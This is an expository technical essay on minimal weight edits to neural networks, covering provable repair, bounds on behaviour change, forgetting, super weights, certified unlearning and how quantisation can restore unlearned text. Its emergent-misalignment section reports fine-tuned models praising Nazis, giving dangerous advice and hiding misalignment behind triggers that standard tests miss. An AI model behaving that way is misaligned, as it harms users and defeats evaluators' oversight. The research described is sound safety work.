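Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the switching problem by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy stays frozen and determines which neurons are on. The second copy calculates the output using those on-off settings. If the editor changes only one layer of the second copy, the settings stay fixed and the output is linear in the changes. A linear programme can then find the smallest change to that layer that works.

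This minimum applies to the two-copy network, which needs both sets of weights to run. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting it back to an ordinary network for future work, so their proof doesn't establish the smallest edit to the original model.

Fixed settings also allow a guarantee for infinitely many inputs. With ReLU neurons, the output is a set of straight pieces that meet at bends, and editing the second copy doesn't move the bends. A straight piece stays within a permitted range if both of its ends do. In one example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The only bend in that interval is at 1, so the programme only has to check the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Changing one weight by 0.2 is enough to keep the output in range.

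Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks.

| Network | Parameters | What the repair had to cover | Time | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 points |
| Digit classifier, second layer | 88,010 | 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy one | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 points |
| Digit classifier, last layer | 88,010 | The same 100 lines | 18 s | 5.9 points |
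| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input space | 21 s | None in 5,466 tests |

The photograph result is for the layer whose repair did the least damage. Of the ten layers tested, seven could be repaired, two provably could not, and the attempt on the remaining one timed out. Fine-tuning the whole network also corrected all 752 photographs, but it lost at least 13.4 points and took more than an hour.

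For the aircraft network, the guarantee covers only ten two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional space. The repaired network also gave safe advice on 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe cases outside those slices.

### Larger models, weaker guarantees

More recent work has extended to language models by giving up the proof that the edit is the smallest. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, by changing the second-to-last layer, a matrix of 589,824 weights. The method approximates the effect of a small change by a straight line, finds the smallest change that works under this approximation, then updates the approximation and repeats. This took four to six rounds in the paper's tests.

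WARP corrected every example in four tests of 47 to 108 examples each. Anyone can confirm this without a proof by running the finished model on those examples. But the process doesn't prove that the total change is the smallest that works. WARP may also start with ordinary fine-tuning to make the layer easier to repair, and a budget measured from the original checkpoint would have to include that change.

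The repairs also lowered accuracy on ordinary examples, from about 98% to between 91% and 93% for judging sentiment, and from 99% to between 84% and 86% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A low-rank adapter on the same layer kept this accuracy at 97% or more, but it corrected only 45.5% to 91.9% of the targeted examples.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of a protected attribute such as gender. Its guarantee covers whole regions of inputs. For each person in the repair set, ProF calculates bounds on the values that could reach the last layer for anyone similar. It then finds the smallest L1 change to the last layer that makes the decision the same for all values within each person's bounds.

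The bounds include combinations that no real input can produce, so the edit may be larger than necessary. In a two-neuron example from the paper, simple bounds on each neuron require a total change of 0.129. By my calculation, ProF's tighter bounds reduce this to 0.098, and 0.075 is enough for the inputs that can occur. ProF also adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent before it repairs the last one, and it doesn't minimise the size of that adjustment.

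Other methods, such as *PRUNE* (2025) for unlearning, attach new units to a network instead of changing its weights. The original weights may then not change at all, so a budget also has to count the added parameters.

### What the proof covers

A proof that a correction is minimal applies to the listed inputs, the chosen norm and the layers that the editor was allowed to change, and does not guarantee anything about behaviour on other inputs. Refaeli and Katz corrected a digit classifier thousands of times, each time finding the smallest L∞ change to its last layer that fixed one or two images. After one-image repairs, the classifier's accuracy on all digits averaged 93.9% but fell to 58.5% in the worst case, even though no repair moved any weight by more than 0.19. After two-image repairs, the worst case was 31.2%. Allowing changes to two layers shrank the average one-image edit by less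 than 1% and hardly affected accuracy.

An editor can protect a model's other behaviour by adding it to the requirement that the correction must meet. WARP does this with a retain set of 200 or 800 examples whose answers must stay the same. When Hsu and colleagues left out the retain set, accuracy on ordinary examples fell almost to zero. Each added example can increase the size of the smallest correction that works, and the proof still covers only the examples in the requirement.

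The smallest edit also only just meets the requirement, because otherwise the editor could shrink it further. Rounding can therefore make the network fail the requirement again. In the toy network, storing the weight of −1.01 in bfloat16 changes it to about −1.008, which cuts the margin between the scores from 0.1 to 0.08. The answer is still right, but the edited network no longer meets the stated requirement. A proof about the edited weights therefore has to use the number format the model will run in. Cryptographic proofs that an editor followed a stated procedure are a separate matter.

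### Fast edits without a proof

Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, train one network to edit others. This metanetwork takes in a model's weights and produces the edited weights in a single pass. Its training minimises

change in the model's outputs + λ × violation of the requirement,

averaged over many models. This is a penalty, so it guarantees neither compliance nor a limit on the damage, and neither term measures the size of δ.

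They tested three requirements on small classifiers trained on census and bank marketing records. The times are for the census models.

| Requirement | Metanetwork | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Use fewer items of personal data | 0.03 s | 32 s with retraining |
| Make error rates more equal for men and women | 0.03 s | 0.08 to 4.36 s |
| Set more weights to zero | 0.03 s | 0.003 to 0.41 s |

In all three tasks, the metanetwork generally changed the models' outputs less than the alternatives did for the same degree of compliance. But it needs many models to learn from: Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 4,000 networks per dataset and saved each at three stages. A metanetwork trained on one task also can't edit models built for another. They tested only simple networks with layers at most 64 neurons wide. They recommend that experts assess every edited model before use.

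General-purpose language models can now edit small networks too. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention. They had planted flaws in 18 networks of 433 parameters each. Working without data or code, the model identified and repaired 16 of the flaws, changing a median of three parameters. In tests on about 420,000 requests, 14 of the repairs changed no correct decisions. Fine-tuning with the networks' original training schedule repaired all 18 but changed at least 432 parameters each time.

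The model had instructions to make the smallest set of changes, but there was no proof that it had done so. Some repairs changed few parameters but moved them very far, to values as high as 20 million. Every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, usually by sending every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A wrong diagnosis could do harm even with very few changes. In one healthy network, the model changed two parameters and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

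Nusrat and Nusrat did not test formal methods but expect these methods to do better on networks this small. If someone writes the clinical protocol as code, a verifier can either prove that a 433-parameter network follows it or find a request on which the network fails.

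## Does a small parameter change mean a small change in behaviour?

The smallest edit that corrects an error can still damage a network's other answers, as the repairs to the digit classifier showed. But there is a sound argument that small edits should have small effects, and for a single layer it amounts to a proof.

### A guarantee for one layer

By the definition of the spectral norm, an update δ shifts a layer's output for the input x by no more than the norm times the length of x:

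‖δx‖₂ ≤ (spectral norm of δ) × ‖x‖₂.

This bound holds for every input, including untested ones. Update C, which moved a million weights up or down at random by 0.001, has a spectral norm of about 0.063. If the input has length 10, the output moves by at most about 0.63.

For an update to the last layer, the bound can guarantee that particular answers stay the same. A shift of length d in the layer's output changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 × d. If the update has a spectral norm of 0.01 and the input to the layer has length 10, the shift is at most 0.1 and the gap changes by at most about 0.14. The network therefore keeps its answer wherever the top score leads by more than that. Where the lead is smaller, the answer may change.

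### Why the bound fails in deep networks

An edit to an early layer also changes what every later layer receives. Each later layer can stretch the difference by up to its own spectral norm, and ReLU neurons never enlarge it. If the update to the first layer has a spectral norm of ε, and each of the other L − 1 layers has a spectral norm of s, then

shift in the output ≤ ε × s^(L−1) × ‖x‖₂.

With ε = 0.01, s = 2, 32 layers and an input of length 1, the bound is 0.01 × 2³¹, or about 21 million, which is correct but too large to be useful. If the edit changes every layer by ε, the bound is roughly 32 times larger.

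The real shift is usually far smaller than the bound. It reaches the bound only if the difference leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. A large square matrix of random weights stretches most inputs only about half as much as its worst-case input. If all 31 later layers stretched the difference by about half their maximum, the shift would be about 0.01 instead of 21 million. An editor can measure the typical stretching on sample inputs, but this gives an estimate for similar inputs rather than a guarantee for all inputs.

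### A formula for very small updates

KL divergence is zero when the edited model is identical to the original, and it can never be negative. The original parameters are therefore at the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero, and for a tiny update only the curvature matters:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the full Fisher table. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for language models. The formula's error is third order in the size of the update, so halving a tiny update cuts the KL to about a quarter and the error to about an eighth.

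The formula becomes unreliable as the update grows. Suppose the spam network has an output bias and gives an email a 90% probability of being spam. F for the bias is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Change in the bias | KL by the formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 |
| −3 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| +3 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The formula gives the same answer for a rise and a fall of 3, and it is wrong by a factor of about two in both cases. A limit on the norm doesn't show whether an update is small enough for the formula to be accurate, because that depends on how quickly the curvature changes. F also depends on the sample of inputs.

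### Which measure predicts forgetting?

Theory alone doesn't settle which measure of an update best predicts damage. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures in the study that traced sparse updates to bfloat16. They trained a small three-layer network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. For each picture of a digit, the network only had to name a digit that was also odd or also even, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all right answers for a picture of a 4. The network could therefore get every answer right in many different ways.

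They then trained the network further on digits alone and recorded how far its accuracy on clothing fell. Some runs used reinforcement learning, which rewarded any right answer, and others used supervised training with fixed labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They varied the learning rate and saved models partway through, which gave about 500 models per method. For each measure, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

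| Measure of the change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits (original model first) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits (edited model first) | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance of the weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 change in the network's internal numbers | 0.55 |
| L1 distance of the weights | 0.34 |

Some networks moved a long way without forgetting, and others forgot after moving only a little. The Fisher-weighted distance did much worse than KL at predicting forgetting, even though it used inputs from the old task, possibly because the updates were too large for the local formula to be accurate.

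Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible KL, and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the experiment deliberately lowered the KL and reduced forgetting without using reinforcement learning.

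The evidence from language models is weaker. When the researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, KL predicted the loss of other abilities with an R² of 0.71. The table compares KL with the weight measures only for the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no explanation for why a change in behaviour on the new task should harm performance on old ones.

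Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser relation between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. A straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained one model on exam questions in two ways, the version with a KL of 3.0 lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks, and the version with a KL of 9.2 lost 11.9. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, the same model had a KL of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points. KL was much higher on the puzzle for every training method, so pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation. Even so, an operator would need a different KL limit for each kind of task.

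The choice of inputs may explain some of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation and reading financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting too. The usual KL penalty, which covers only the task being learned, did not prevent it and made the new task harder to learn. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is a good proxy only when the old and new inputs are similar.

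Their own remedy marks the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises the L1 size of later changes to them. This consistently reduced forgetting, so a limit on parameter changes can work well if it protects the right parameters. The total change across the whole model doesn't distinguish those weights from the rest.

### When the smaller update has the wider side effect

Besides forgetting, a possible side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the lowest rank an update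 can have.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model would learn the broad behaviour when the training data require only the narrow one. They trained a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

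They next tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects failed, but adding a KL penalty to keep the model's answers on other subjects close to the original model's worked. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions by scaling each update up and down and recording the loss on the medical training data. They did this for rank-1 adapters, rank-32 adapters and single vectors added to one layer's output. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the broad solution's. The narrow solution was also more sensitive to random noise. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.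 One possible reason is that a narrow solution also has to separate medical questions from all others.

I infer from those measurements that a limit on the norm could favour the wider side effect. Suppose the broad update reaches its lowest loss at a norm of 1 and the narrow one at 1.5. A limit of 1 permits the full broad update but only a weakened version of the narrow one. Training that minimises the loss within that limit would then be even more likely to find the broad update. A much tighter limit might prevent the model from learning either. The measurements come from changes to a single layer, so they may not apply to an edit spread over a whole model or to a limit on the number of changed weights.

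#### How robust is the effect?

Later work gives reasons for caution about emergent misalignment itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one language model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the effect, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove it, even when risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also did not find the sudden internal change that earlier work had linked to the effect. They did not compare the norms of broad and narrow solutions, so their results do not test the earlier finding about them.

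Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a judge model marked as misaligned 5.9% of the coherent answers given after training on aesthetic preferences. A low rate of misaligned answers may therefore be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone did not cause it in the other models. They found support for the effect but not for the usual way of measuring it, and they warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned.

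Some independent evidence also suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned one narrow task equally well but was less broadly misaligned. They found no strong example.

### One weight that can ruin a language model

A count budget of one permits a disastrous edit. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. They compared the result with that of zeroing 7,000 other large weights, using perplexity, a score that rises as a model gives lower probabilities to real text.

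| Edit to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so the edit that did almost no harm was the larger one by L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input. The product is enormous, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry it unchanged through the rest of the model. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words. Asked to continue "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the top choice of the model without the weight was "the", at 9.0%. The one-layer bound allows for such cases because it multiplies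 the size of the update by the length of the input vector.

Not every model is known to have such a weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at the published locations. In five others, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect. That method may have missed the important weights, since the super weight in Llama-7B isn't the model's largest.

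They also showed that two edits with the same count budget can have very different effects. A model with about a billion parameters started with 60.7% accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Training only the 4,096 weights that ranked highest as candidate super weights reduced this to 26.3%, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%.

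An editor can guard against this danger by locating the super weights in advance and freezing them. Yu and colleagues find these weights by running the model on one prompt and looking for extreme values. Edits to other weights can still change the inputs that the frozen weights multiply.

### Is a small edit easier to investigate?

Defenders of parameter budgets can accept all this and still argue that a small edit is easier to investigate and undo when something goes wrong. An investigator can rule out the frozen parameters, reverse the edit exactly and focus tests on what changed.

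#### Excluding the frozen parameters

If a fault appears after an edit and nothing else has changed, at least one of the changed parameters must be part of the cause. An investigator can undo half of the changes, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. If one weight is responsible, 18 tests are enough to find it among the 201,222 that STEU can change. The search is much harder if the fault depends on several changes together.

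Frozen parameters can still contribute to a fault after an edit, because the edit changes their inputs. Subramanian and colleagues note that low-rank adapters in attention layers leave the super weights unchanged but alter the inputs to them. An investigator may therefore have to examine the whole model to explain how the fault works. A fault that existed before the edit may lie entirely in the frozen parameters.

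#### Reversing the edit

An operator who has saved the old values can put them back and recover the original model exactly. This is safer than subtracting the update, which can leave rounding errors. For STEU, the old values and their positions would take about 1.5 megabytes, compared with more than 400 for the full model.

An operator who keeps the old checkpoint can exactly reverse an edit of any size, so for this purpose the budget only saves storage. Reversal also brings back the error the edit was meant to correct, and it can't undo decisions people made using the faulty model. Later edits that depended on the reversed one may stop working.

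Restoring parameters is much more reliable than trying to remove a fault by further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models appeared aligned on standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code.

#### Targeting the tests

For some edits, the list of changed parameters shows which inputs can't be affected. If an editor changes only the embeddings of 256 tokens in a clinical classifier, the output stays identical for any note that contains none of those tokens, so testers can skip those notes. This no longer holds if the edit also changes the output layer, as the full version of STEU does, because every note passes through that layer.

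Most edits to the middle of a language model affect almost every input, so a list of changed weights gives testers little help in choosing prompts. They need to know what data the editor used. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked for help with boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. A tester who had seen the recipes could have thought of asking about fish, but one who had seen only the changed weights would have had no reason to.

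### Setting the budget on outputs

An operator could instead limit the change in the model's answers, for instance by requiring that

average KL over a chosen set of inputs ≤ B.

The set would leave out the questions whose answers the edit is supposed to change. Rewriting the network without changing its function would not affect the result. In the medical experiment, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had about twice the KL of the narrow one, even on medical questions. A KL limit would therefore favour the narrow solution, while a norm limit could favour the broad one.

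Low KL can also guarantee that performance does not fall far. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in a model's average score on an old task is at most

R × √(H × KL / 2),

where R is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average per token. The KL has to come from the old task's inputs and the text that the old model would write in response. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 guarantees a change of no more than 0.07. With a KL of 0.02 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

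#### The choice of inputs

An output budget covers only the inputs in the test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When instructed to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the model gave misaligned answers to the same questions 25.0% of the time. This model could have passed a budget measured on the standard questions.

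An average can hide a rare fault even when the test includes a prompt that triggers it. If one prompt in 10,000 has a KL of 5 and the rest show no change, the average is only 0.0005. Limiting the largest KL on any tested prompt would catch this fault, but only if the test included that prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000.

KL also measures how much the probabilities changed, not how much the change matters. Lowering the probability of spam from 51% to 49% reverses the decision with a KL of 0.0008. Rewording a correct answer can produce a much larger KL without harming anyone. An operator may therefore need separate limits on changed decisions and harmful answers. Even a single misalignment rate can be too coarse. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same rate could differ widely in how often they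 deceived, discriminated or gave dangerous information.

An editor who knows the test inputs can also train the model to pass. Soligo and colleagues saw how this might happen by accident. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the same update. The penalty had suppressed the behaviour without preventing the model from learning it. Keeping some test inputs secret makes it harder to train a model to pass deliberately, and scaling up the update is an easy extra check for anyone who has both checkpoints.

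To check an output budget, an auditor has to run both models, and the result depends on the sample, the judge if there is one, and any randomness in the answers. An auditor can check a parameter budget by comparing two files, which avoids these problems, but parameter change predicts behaviour less well. An operator can set both, using the parameter limit to keep the edit easy to list and the output limit to control its known side effects.

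## Does a small edit delete information, and does the deletion last?

An edited model can stay within both its parameter and output limits and still hold the data an editor meant to delete, because neither limit measures the model's distance from the retrained reference. Certified removal is a way to prove that an edited model is close to that reference without retraining for every deletion request.

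### Hiding the difference under noise

If the original model and the retrained reference are at most a distance D apart, an editor can add random noise to every parameter until the difference between them is too faint to detect. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, use a standard definition that makes this exact. For every set O of possible parameter values, an unlearning method must satisfy

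Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference is in O] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Here ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small probability that allows for rare exceptions. This δ is not the update, which happens to have the same letter. In words, nobody who examines the finished parameters can tell with much confidence whether the forget set was in the training data.

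With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 10% probability for the reference can have a probability of at most about 27% for the unlearned model. If an observer is equally likely to be shown the reference or the unlearned model, they can guess which one it is correctly at most 73% of the time. With ε = 0.1, this falls to about 52%.

The reference in this definition is a retrained model that has been through the same noisy procedure, so the guarantee can hold even if neither model works well. Replacing every weight with a random number would satisfy it with ε = 0.

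For a single addition of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds with

ε = qD² / (2σ²) + log(1/δ) / (q − 1)

for any q above 1. If D = 1 and δ = 0.00001, reaching ε = 1 takes a σ of about 4.9, with q at its best value of 24.5. The noise in each parameter is then nearly five times the whole distance between the two models. Every parameter needs it, because the editor doesn't know in which direction the models differ. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 4.9 × √1,000,000 = 4,900. This kind of removal therefore changes every parameter and moves the model thousands of times further than D, which would break almost any parameter-change budget.

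#### Adding the noise in stages

Noisy fine-tuning, an existing method, trains on the retain set and adds noise to every parameter at each step. When Dolgova and Stich tried it on an image classifier, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary training didn't restore it.

They instead divide the parameter space into k perpendicular subspaces and add noise to one at a time while the others stay frozen. If the difference between the models is spread evenly, each subspace contains 1/k of D². The same σ then uses up 1/k of the first term in the formula for each subspace, and the k shares add up to the original total, so the guarantee stays the same. The noise vector at each step is shorter by a factor of √k, so training can repair the damage as it goes. They add noise to every subspace because the deleted data may have influenced any of them.

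Dolgova and Stich also use a smaller D, considering only the distance between an original and a retrained model that share their random seeds and data order. Without this matching, D could be large, since independently retrained models can lie as far from each other as from the original. The earlier proof covered any two starting models within a fixed radius, including untrained ones. A guarantee that broad can't combine high accuracy with much less computation than retraining, because if a few noisy steps could produce an accurate model from any start, they would also be a quick way to train a new model.

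The method's weak point is its estimate of D, which comes from ten pairs of training runs. If 10% of all pairs are farther apart than some distance, there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten sampled pairs are. If the estimate proves too low, the editor can recalculate ε for the finished model without editing it again, but the guarantee becomes weaker.

In a test that removed one class from a collection of small photographs, the staged method reached 83.4% accuracy on new images in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. Dolgova and Stich tested only small image classifiers and acknowledge that certified methods are hard to apply to very large models.

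A certificate also holds after later processing. If two models' parameters are nearly indistinguishable, neither rounding them nor further training without the deleted data can make the models easier to tell apart. The usual unlearning methods for language models have no certificate, and rounding can bring back what they removed.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Developers often quantise a language model before release, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. A simple quantiser with N bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

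step = (largest weight, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1).

When weights with magnitudes up to 1 are stored in 4 bits, the step between grid points is 1/8, or 0.125. Weights of 0.3 and 0.301 are both rounded to 0.25. As with bfloat16, an edit changes the stored value only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two grid points, such as 0.3125. If the weights are evenly spread, a shift of 0.001 does this for 0.001/0.125 = 0.8% of them. With 8 bits, the step is 1/128, or about 0.0078, and the same shift changes the stored values of 12.8% of the weights.

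A weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step. For example, 0.312 rounds to 0.25 and 0.313 rounds to 0.375, so a shift of 0.001 becomes one of 0.125. The average shift over all the weights is still about 0.001, but it is now concentrated in the 0.8% that were near a boundary.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, were the first to show how much this matters for unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat the forgotten text as a bad answer. They ran each alone, with extra training on the retain set, and with a KL penalty on the retain set, for six methods in all. One dataset was BBC news articles. In the other, the forget set was the Harry Potter novels and the retain set came from a fan wiki.

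Models edited with the four methods that also protect other knowledge retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The table shows how closely each model continued passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
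| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference method with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference method with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's score, so it does not create the memory of the text, and the unlearned models must still have held it. Two more elaborate 4-bit quantisers gave similar results on the news articles. Gradient ascent without protection scored zero at every precision, but it also scored zero on the retain set.

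Zhang and colleagues blame two practices that keep updates small. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 or more in ordinary training, and they add penalties that hold the model close to the original.

The size of the effect depends on how the editor tunes the method. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested the same four protected methods on the same benchmark. When they updated all the weights, 4-bit quantisation didn't restore the text of the novels. Scores for both versions of gradient ascent stayed at 0.0. Scores for the two preference methods, which had left much more of the text in place before quantisation, fell from 54.6 and 51.4 to 41.2 and 38.7.

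### How far can each weight move?

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much gradient ascent with retain training changed the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. They then quantised the original and unlearned models and compared the stored values.

| Format | Grid step for the whole model | Weights with the same stored value |
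|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.19% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% |

The 4-bit figure is rounded, but the largest change in the model, 0.0165, was only a sixteenth of a step. These steps are unusually coarse because a single grid covers every weight and the most extreme weights set its scale. With a separate grid for each weight matrix, the 4-bit overlap was 99.94%.

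Other formats scale the grid more finely. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (*Forgetting That Sticks*, 2026) calculate that the narrowest step in NF4, a common 4-bit format, is about 0.00084 for an eight-billion-parameter language model. An average change of 0.00003 is still only a twenty-eighth of that step. Across the existing methods they tested, typical changes were between 47 and 828 times too small.

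They trace this to the limit on damage to other knowledge. For a small edit, the increase in the loss on the retain set is roughly ½ Σ Fᵢδᵢ², where Fᵢ is the Fisher value of weight i. If that increase may be at most h, and n weights with an average Fisher value of F share the change equally, each can move by at most

√(2h / (nF)).

With h = 0.02, F = 1 and all eight billion weights, the limit is 0.0000022, about 1/380 of the NF4 step. If the edit changes 1% of the weights, each can move ten times as far. For each changed weight to move a full NF4 step, the edit would have to change fewer than about 57,000 weights, or less than 0.001% of the model.

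### Concentrating the change or enlarging it

An editor can respond by concentrating the update in fewer weights, making the changes larger, or both. Zhang and colleagues' SURE method does both. It edits only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set, as SalUn does, and uses a higher learning rate. On the novels, this reduced the 4-bit scores of the preference methods from 66.0 to 0.0 and from 70.9 to 16.1. But it could severely damage the model elsewhere. With gradient ascent and retain training, a score for general factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0.0. They also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

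#### Larger differences in the outputs

Quantisation-aware training normally simulates rounding while the model trains. QUAIL has a similar aim but works on the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. It adds a penalty whenever a logit on the forget set is too close to its original value:

penalty = average of max(0, m − |new logit − old logit|),

where Mishra and Mehreen set the margin m to 0.5. They argue that a large change in the logits forces the weights to cross grid boundaries. This doesn't follow, because many tiny changes can add up. If a logit rises by 1 for each unit increase in any of 10,000 weights, moving each by 0.00005 is enough to meet the margin.

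The penalty had almost no benefit on the news articles. At 4 bits, the score for reproducing the articles was 24.4 without the penalty and 24.2 with its best setting, and every other setting made the score worse.

#### Low-rank adapters

Abitante and colleagues train low-rank adapters with learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0007, then merge them into the model before quantising it. This makes the changes larger and confines them to a few directions, but they still spread across many weights.

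For the preference method with retain training, the adapters cut the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised the score on the retain set from 50.2 to 58.1. But the score for answering questions about the novels also rose, from 25.6 to 36.6. On the news articles, the same switch to adapters raised the reproduction score from 23.9 to 37.8. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, the adapters reduced the score for questions about the novels to 0.0. A retrained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments scored 24.1 at 4 bits, so a score of zero suggests that the edit went too far.

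#### Selected layers and the bin-change fraction

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, rank layers by the size of their gradient on the forget set divided by its size on the retain set. Their method, FOM-UL, edits the highest-ranked layers and adds more only if the model still remembers too much. To measure how much of an edit survives rounding, they use the bin-change fraction:

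BCF = (edited weights whose quantised value changed) / (all edited weights).

Researchers tested several methods on a model with a billion parameters. The memorisation scores run from 0 to 10, and the original model scored 5.80 at full precision.

| Method | BCF at 4 bits | Memorisation, full precision | Memorisation, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.7% | 4.24 | 5.94 |
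| Preference method with retain training | 0.9% | 2.06 | 3.68 |
| LUNAR, which redirects internal signals | 2.1% | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| SURE with the preference method | 2.8% | 1.60 | 2.42 |
| FOM-UL | 5.6% | 1.24 | 2.44 |

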